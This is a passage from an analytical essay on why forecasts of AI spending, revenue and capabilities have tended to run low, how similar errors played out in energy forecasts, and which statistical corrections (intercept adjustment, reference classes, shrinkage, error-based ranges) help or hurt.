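Selective coverage can make the record look even more one-sided. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 50 turn out too low and 50 too high. If journalists and researchers later write about 60% of the low ones and 20% of the high ones, the published record contains 30 low forecasts and 10 high ones, so 75% are too low, compared with 79% in the table. Such unequal attention is plausible during a boom, because an analyst who missed a $300 billion rise makes a better story than one whose forecast was slightly too high, but nobody has measured it for AI.

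Tournaments and surveys avoid much of this selection because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score every question.

### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

The best record of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters also underestimated the cost of training. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

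Participants underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four tests of AI systems:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

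The four results are not independent, because they all came from the same advances in language models. They also measure what AI can do, which a forecaster could underestimate while still being right about chips or revenue.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were evidently not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Those forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, which are larger than any error in the table of AI forecasts. Adjusting all the participants' technology forecasts toward faster progress by a common factor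 would have improved the ones about AI but worsened the ones about hydrogen and carbon capture.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in neither group did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

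This result supports checking expert forecasts against a simple trend, but it favours trend extrapolation in AI less than it first appears to. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would have failed badly for AI spending. Extending a trend in AI works only if the forecaster picks the right one, as shown by OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, which did not last.

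### Longer records from energy

Energy agencies have published forecasts for decades, so their records cover more than one boom. People who want to raise AI forecasts cite solar power most readily. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the IEA's main scenario with the solar capacity installed each year. Every edition started from the latest, higher figure and then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly constant.

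That method produces a permanent error. If installations grow 25% a year and each edition assumes they will stay at the current level, every five-year projection is too low by a factor of 1.25⁵, or about three. Each edition's projection for a given year is 25% higher than the previous edition's. These revisions never shrink, as a learning forecaster's would, because the agency updates the starting level but not the growth rate.

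Even the IEA's most favourable scenarios greatly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The agency's forecasts, which are distinct from its scenarios, also rose. In 2021 it raised its forecast for growth in wind and solar by more than 25%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) reports that by late 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier. The IEA attributed the 2022 increase partly to new government policies, some of which were new information.

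Commercial forecasters made similar errors. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124–157 GW of new solar capacity in 2021, and later raised the forecast to 160–209 GW. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW during the pandemic. Both examples come from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

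The run of increases ended in October 2025, when the IEA lowered its forecast of solar growth for 2025–2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). Anyone who expected another increase because the agency had always revised upward would have been wrong about that edition. It is too early to tell whether the new forecast is also too low.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, scores its own projections. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares its central projections since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. Of 31 variables, 20 were too high more often than too low. These are the results for some of them:

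| Variable | Share of projections that were too high | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 19.9% | 46.2% |
| Wind generation | 16.2% | 29.4% |
| Gas-fired generation | 8.1% | 19.8% |
| Nuclear generation | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| Coal-fired generation | 97.8% | 48.8% |
| Total electricity sales | 70.5% | 7.4% |

Errors in forecasts of electricity generation partly offset each other because the sources together have to meet projected demand. An agency that expects too much coal power will tend to expect too little power from another source. AI forecasts don't have this constraint, but the EIA's record shows that one model's projections can be far too low for a fast-growing part of a system and too high for the whole. The EIA usually underestimated solar power and overestimated electricity sales.

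The EIA attributes much of the bias to its deliberate assumption that current laws will not change. Its main projection has tax credits for wind and solar expire on schedule, although Congress extended them several times. New efficiency rules also reduced energy use below what the model projected. Anyone who expected Congress to keep acting as before could have foreseen these errors. The assumption explains less about the commercial solar forecasts, whose makers were free to predict new policies.

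Nuclear power is the usual counterexample to solar. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest planned five plants and finished one, which shows how costly high expectations can be. But the EIA's projections of nuclear generation for 2006–2021 missed by only about 4% on average in either direction, though they were too high 63% of the time. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) again finds that nuclear output stayed close to projections, with misses both ways when owners changed their plans to retire plants or renew licences. The American nuclear fleet was changing slowly by then, which makes any quantity easier to forecast.

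A single event can skew the EIA's percentages, as it can a count of AI revisions. The agency compares each year's outcome with every earlier edition that projected it, so the fall in energy use during the pandemic made many old projections too high at once. The EIA says formal tests would be needed to confirm bias.

The direction of the error can also reverse. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* covering editions up to 2011, 62.0% of projections of American crude oil production were too high. In the 2022 review, the share was 31.6%. New drilling methods had raised shale output so quickly that even the EIA's case with abundant oil and gas underestimated it. Anyone who lowered the agency's next oil forecasts because of the 2011 record would have made them less accurate.

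## How biased forecasts can be corrected

The third premise in the case for raising AI forecasts is that forecasters will repeat their past errors. They will if the cause of those errors persists. The IEA, for example, assumed for years that solar installations would stay level. But almost half of the AI Digest survey's error on 2025 revenue came from an out-of-date figure on the form, and forecasters who start from a current figure will not repeat that part.

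A single correction would not have suited every question in that survey either. By Epoch AI's figures, its participants underestimated how AI systems would score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (they expected 62%, and the actual score was 82%), but overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems (they expected 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%).

### Adding the average past error

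The simplest correction adds the average past error to the next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction, because it shifts the forecast up or down without changing its slope. For quantities that grow exponentially, the forecaster instead multiplies the next forecast by the geometric mean of the past ratios of outcome to forecast. If those ratios were 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2, a forecast of $500 billion becomes about $600 billion.

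The correction removes bias but adds noise, because a few past errors give only a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose the true bias is μ and individual errors scatter around it with variance σ². The expected squared error of the next forecast is then

without correction: μ² + σ²

with the average of n past errors: σ² + σ² ÷ n

The correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than σ ÷ √n, the standard error of the estimate. The three log errors for the four companies' capital spending average 0.33, with a standard error of 0.14, which meets this condition. But all three errors come from one boom, so the true scatter is probably larger than it looks.

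Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, found the same trade-off in economic models. Corrections can reduce bias after the economy has shifted in a way the model missed, especially when the shift lasts, but they can also increase the variance of the errors.

The past forecasts used to work out a correction also need to have been made about as far ahead of the outcome as the forecast being corrected. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asked for the three developers' combined run rate at the end of 2025. The community's estimate was $15.7 billion in February 2025, $17.5 billion in March and $29.9 billion in August, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Multiplying the February estimate by 1.9 would have corrected it, but doing the same in August would have raised an estimate that was only $0.5 billion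 too low to $57 billion.

### Borrowing a record from other projects

A forecaster with no track record can use the errors in past forecasts of similar projects (a reference class). The forecaster collects the ratio of final cost to forecast cost for each finished project, decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and uses the distribution of ratios to find how much to raise the new forecast.

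*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) found that 258 transport projects cost on average 28% more than forecast, and that railways cost 45% more. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years, which is much stronger evidence of a persistent bias than AI forecasters have from a single boom. In guidance for the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI (2004) recommended adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance.

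There is some evidence that reference class forecasting works. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with common alternatives on real projects and found that it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. The UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias sets upper limits on the extra capital cost to allow for, at 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development. Planners start from the upper limit and lower it as they show they have dealt with particular risks. An AI data centre has features of all three classes, so the starting estimate for a $10 billion site could be from $12.4 billion to $30 billion.

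These increases also correct the estimated cost of a project whose scope is fixed. Forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending were too low largely because the companies decided to build more, and forecasters cannot predict such decisions from a record of railway overruns.

### Correcting by less than the full error

A small sample justifies only part of the correction. Let b be the typical size of bias in forecasts of this kind, and s the standard error of the estimated bias, both in logarithms. The forecaster multiplies the estimated bias by

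b² ÷ (b² + s²)

In August 2026, analysts expected the four companies to spend $935 billion in 2027. The closest past comparison is the August 2025 forecast for 2026, and the latest guidance for 2026 is 1.82 times that forecast. Applying the full factor gives $1.7 trillion, which would require spending to grow about 130% in 2027. With b at 0.3 and s at 0.24 (the scatter of the three capital-spending errors), the forecaster keeps 61% of the correction and gets about $1.35 trillion. With b at 0.1, the result is about $1.02 trillion. The corrected forecast therefore depends heavily on how common large biases are, and a single past error is not enough to establish that.

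In *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), Efron and Morris took 18 baseball players' early-season batting averages and moved each towards the group's average. This cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by more than two thirds. The method can do badly for an exceptional player, and if AI is growing in a way that no earlier technology did, the method will correct AI forecasts by too little.

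Forecasters who react to a surprise can easily overcorrect. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the AI Digest survey was still open, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made after it was around 10% above.

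### Ranges built from past errors

Past errors can also show how wide a forecast's range should be. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Improve Energy Forecasting* (Kaack and colleagues, 2017) fitted a normal distribution to the past errors of the EIA's projections and used it to set ranges around new ones. On held-out data, these ranges were more accurate than the spread of the agency's own scenarios. However, the method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and it needs many editions of the same forecast, while few AI forecasts have more than a handful.

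A cruder way to correct ranges is to widen or raise them. In the AI Digest survey, only 57.7% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the ranges would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes. But the forecasts were mostly too low, so raising the ranges would have helped more than widening them.

For exponential trends, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond derived the size of the error from the trend itself in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated each technology's yearly improvement as a constant rate plus random shocks. If K is the standard deviation of yearly growth in logarithms, and the forecaster has estimated the growth rate from m years, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

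K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second is the error in the estimated growth rate, which compounds and becomes the larger term once τ exceeds m. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies by forecasting from many past dates as if each were the present. They found that the errors matched the predicted distribution well once they allowed for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next.

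Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 32% a year on average, with K at 0.21 over five years, based on Vanguard's series up to 2024 and the four companies' growth in 2025. Starting from $410 billion in 2025, the basic formula gives a central forecast of about $540 billion for 2026, with a 90% range of $330–890 billion. The companies' guidance of $720–740 billion is well inside that range. The range for 2028 is $350 billion to $2.5 trillion, and allowing for shocks that carry over would make it wider, so five years of data are too few to predict spending three years ahead with any precision.

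### Combining judgement with a trend

Forecasters can also average a person's forecast with an extrapolated trend. The person may know about new contracts or shortages, while wishful thinking and the habit of expecting growth to slow don't affect the trend. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, gave equal weight to a statistical model and to managers' forecasts of sales and coupon use, and found that the average was more accurate than either.

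Averaging two forecasts helps most when they miss in opposite directions, and it cannot remove an error they share. At the end of 2024, extending the previous year's revenue growth from the correct starting point would have given about $20 billion for the end of 2025, while the AI Digest survey gave $16 billion. Both were too low, so their geometric mean of about $18 billion is still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

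### A test on 2026 revenue

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and AI's effect on productivity among the survey's subjects. Multiplying the survey's median revenue forecast by the previous year's factor of 1.9 reduces the error, measured as a ratio, only if the outcome is more than 1.38 times the median, since 1.38 is the square root of 1.9. If the outcome is lower than that, the corrected forecast is too high and further off than the original.

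For example, Cotra's median forecast, made at about the same time, was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined run rate of $110 billion in December 2026. Anthropic reported $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI was near $50 billion in November, for a total of about $131 billion without xAI. If Anthropic adds $10 billion in each of the last two months of the year and OpenAI's run rate stays level, the two will end the year at about $151 billion.

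| Forecast | Amount | Latest run rate ÷ forecast | Projected year-end ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median | $110 billion | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Multiplied by 1.9 | $209 billion | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Multiplied by 1.4 | $154 billion | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The full correction replaces a forecast that is probably too low with one that is too high by about the same factor. The last row corrects only for the 2025 survey's underestimate of growth, not for the part of the error that came from old data. Cotra started from the December 2025 figure, so she had no reason to expect that part again. A forecaster could have made this distinction in January, because the problem with the old starting figure was already known.

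The full correction would have looked excellent if judged in August. That month, You and Bye estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year, an annual pace of 7.5×. At that pace, it would have reached $225 billion by December.

It also worked better for OpenAI alone. More than 300 people, mostly founders of AI companies, answered a survey at a technology conference. Their median forecast for OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026 was $30 billion, according to a copy of a news report titled *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*. Multiplying by 1.9 gives $57 billion, which is much closer to November's $50 billion. Some respondents may have confused the run rate with the year's total revenue, for which OpenAI's own goal was also $30 billion.

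### The fall in capital spending in 2023

Corrections reduce accuracy most when a trend changes direction. A forecaster who always expected hyperscalers' capital spending to stay at the previous year's level would have been too low in 2021 and 2022, by an average factor of 1.28. Multiplying the 2023 forecast by that factor amounts to extending the average growth of those two years, and would have made the forecast about a third too high. Without the correction, it would have been 3% too high.

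The table shows the results of applying the correction every year, using either the latest error or the average of all errors since 2021. Each entry is the outcome divided by the forecast. Figures up to 2024 come from Vanguard's series. Those for 2025 and 2026 use the four companies' growth, taking the midpoint of October's guidance for 2026.

| Year | No correction | Latest error | Average of past errors |
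|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 2025 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| 2026 | 1.78 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

Correcting each forecast by the latest error failed twice around the turning point. It made the 2023 forecast far too high, and then, because of the small fall in 2023, it made the 2024 forecast slightly worse than no correction. Once the boom was under way, the forecasts corrected this way were nearly right. Correcting by the average of past errors responded more slowly in both directions, so it gave a better forecast for 2024 but forecasts about a quarter too low in each of the last two years.

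Correcting by the latest error cuts the average log error by nearly half over all five years. Almost all of that gain comes from 2025 and 2026, so the method would have looked useless at the end of 2024. A real analyst would have expected some growth, which would have made the uncorrected errors smaller and probably reduced the gain from correcting them.

### Will forecasts remain too low?

Forecasters were still raising their figures in 2026. In January, the research firm Gartner predicted that worldwide AI spending would grow 44% that year to $2.52 trillion, roughly $500 billion more than it had predicted the previous September (CFO Dive, 2026).

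Predictions that the boom was about to slow were also premature. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Understanding AI, 2025), Timothy B. Lee expected big technology companies' capital spending to grow less in 2026 than in 2025. He gave a 75% chance that it would exceed $500 billion. Four of the five companies he listed now plan to spend more than $700 billion between them. Early in 2026, Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's revenue growth might have begun to slow, shortly before the company's revenue run rate more than tripled in a quarter.

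Continued growth at the recent pace would soon require implausible amounts of money. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own compute only if the world total quadruples too. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that annual AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of gross world product, and using up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

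A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so for the compute added to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and about $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute growth at the leading developers has to slow.

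The slowdown could be gradual. If the world's stock of compute has been tripling every year, the total is about 1.5 times the amount added in the latest year. If spending then stayed flat, chips kept improving by 30% a year and no old chips retired, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Power and packaging shortages could reduce this growth.

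Revenue growth faces a similar limit. You and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast.

Finance could become a constraint much sooner. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) considered a crash highly likely because investors would probably lose patience before AI earned enough. It cited the consultancy Bain's estimate that AI companies will need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they are expected to require, but will fall $800 billion short. Technology companies had also moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets, which spreads any losses to other lenders. Hyperscalers' capital spending was still growing rapidly in the third quarter of 2026, but SemiAnalysis cited the same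 weakness in finance for its November cut.

However, Bain's shortfall is itself a forecast, which implies revenue of $1.2 trillion in 2030. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. If Bain is counting the same market, revenue would have to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to reach its forecast, and 1.7-fold a year to eliminate the shortfall. If Bain has underestimated revenue by as much as forecasters did in 2025, there will be no shortfall.

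Many forecasts already assume that growth will slow, so a slowdown would not necessarily make them too high. The four companies spent about $211 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so their quarterly spending in 2027 needs to average only about 11% more than that to reach the $935 billion consensus. This is better evidence than past forecast errors that the 2027 forecast is too low, because it doesn't depend on analysts repeating a mistake. This reasoning could still be wrong if lenders or shareholders force the companies to cut back.

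There is less reason to correct forecasts for 2030 upward. Suppose one-year forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.4. A five-year forecast should then be multiplied by 1.4 if the starting level was wrong, but by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, if the growth rate was wrong. One-year errors are consistent with either cause, and the larger correction would soon run into the limits on money, power and chips.

### Records that make correction possible

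Forecasters can correct their errors only if they keep the old forecasts. A reader who saw only the August version of Metaculus's 2025 revenue question would think the community had been almost exactly right. The February and March versions show that the community's forecast started at about half the outcome. Each archived version should record how many forecasters contributed and what data they had.

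Forecasters should keep definitions fixed and, when one has to change, publish both the old and new versions. Understanding AI puts the 2024 capital spending of five companies, including Oracle, at $241 billion, less than the roughly $250 billion that Kindig gives for four of them. If an analyst took the forecast from one source and the outcome from the other, part of the measured error would come from accounting. For revenue, Epoch AI combines company disclosures and press reports into standardised records of annualised revenue.

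Even a careful definition of revenue can become ambiguous. If Anthropic's rent for xAI's data centres counts as xAI's revenue, the three developers' combined total includes money that one of them paid another. Whoever scores a revenue forecast should settle such questions before knowing which answer favours the forecaster.

A forecast should also state its conditions. When Nvidia gave its guidance for July 2025, it stated how much revenue it expected to lose to export controls on the H20. If the government had then lifted the controls, analysts could have separated the effect of the change from an error in Nvidia's estimate of demand. Without a stated condition, a forecaster can blame any miss on events that the forecast supposedly excluded.

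A published range shows whether an error should have been surprising. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the three developers' run rate would exceed $29.8 billion, and a 15% chance that it would exceed $40 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, which was twice their median but well within what they thought possible. A probability for a single threshold is less useful. Lee's prediction that capital spending would exceed $500 billion would have been equally correct at $510 billion or $900 billion, so it cannot be used to calculate a correction factor.

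Reviews are more trustworthy when forecasters schedule them in advance, because otherwise people tend to review the forecasts that went well. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its predictions from the previous year. One was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. The report counted this as correct because Kimi K3 reached first place in a web-development ranking, but noted that this was not an overall lead. Agreeing on the scoring rule beforehand would leave less room for such judgements. Scoring is also more trustworthy when the scorer has nothing to gain from the contest. Eli Lifland, who decided how questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey resolved, committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard.

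AI Futures Project used its review of AI 2027 to correct the scenario's timetable. It divided the actual pace of progress on each measure by the predicted pace, then stretched the remaining timetable to match. Progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, which moved the scenario's final surge in AI capabilities from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

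The average pace rose to 75% when each prediction was given equal weight, because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The reviewers preferred to weight categories equally because they considered compute less informative about AI progress. Within months they were changing their assumptions in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the reviewers had expected.
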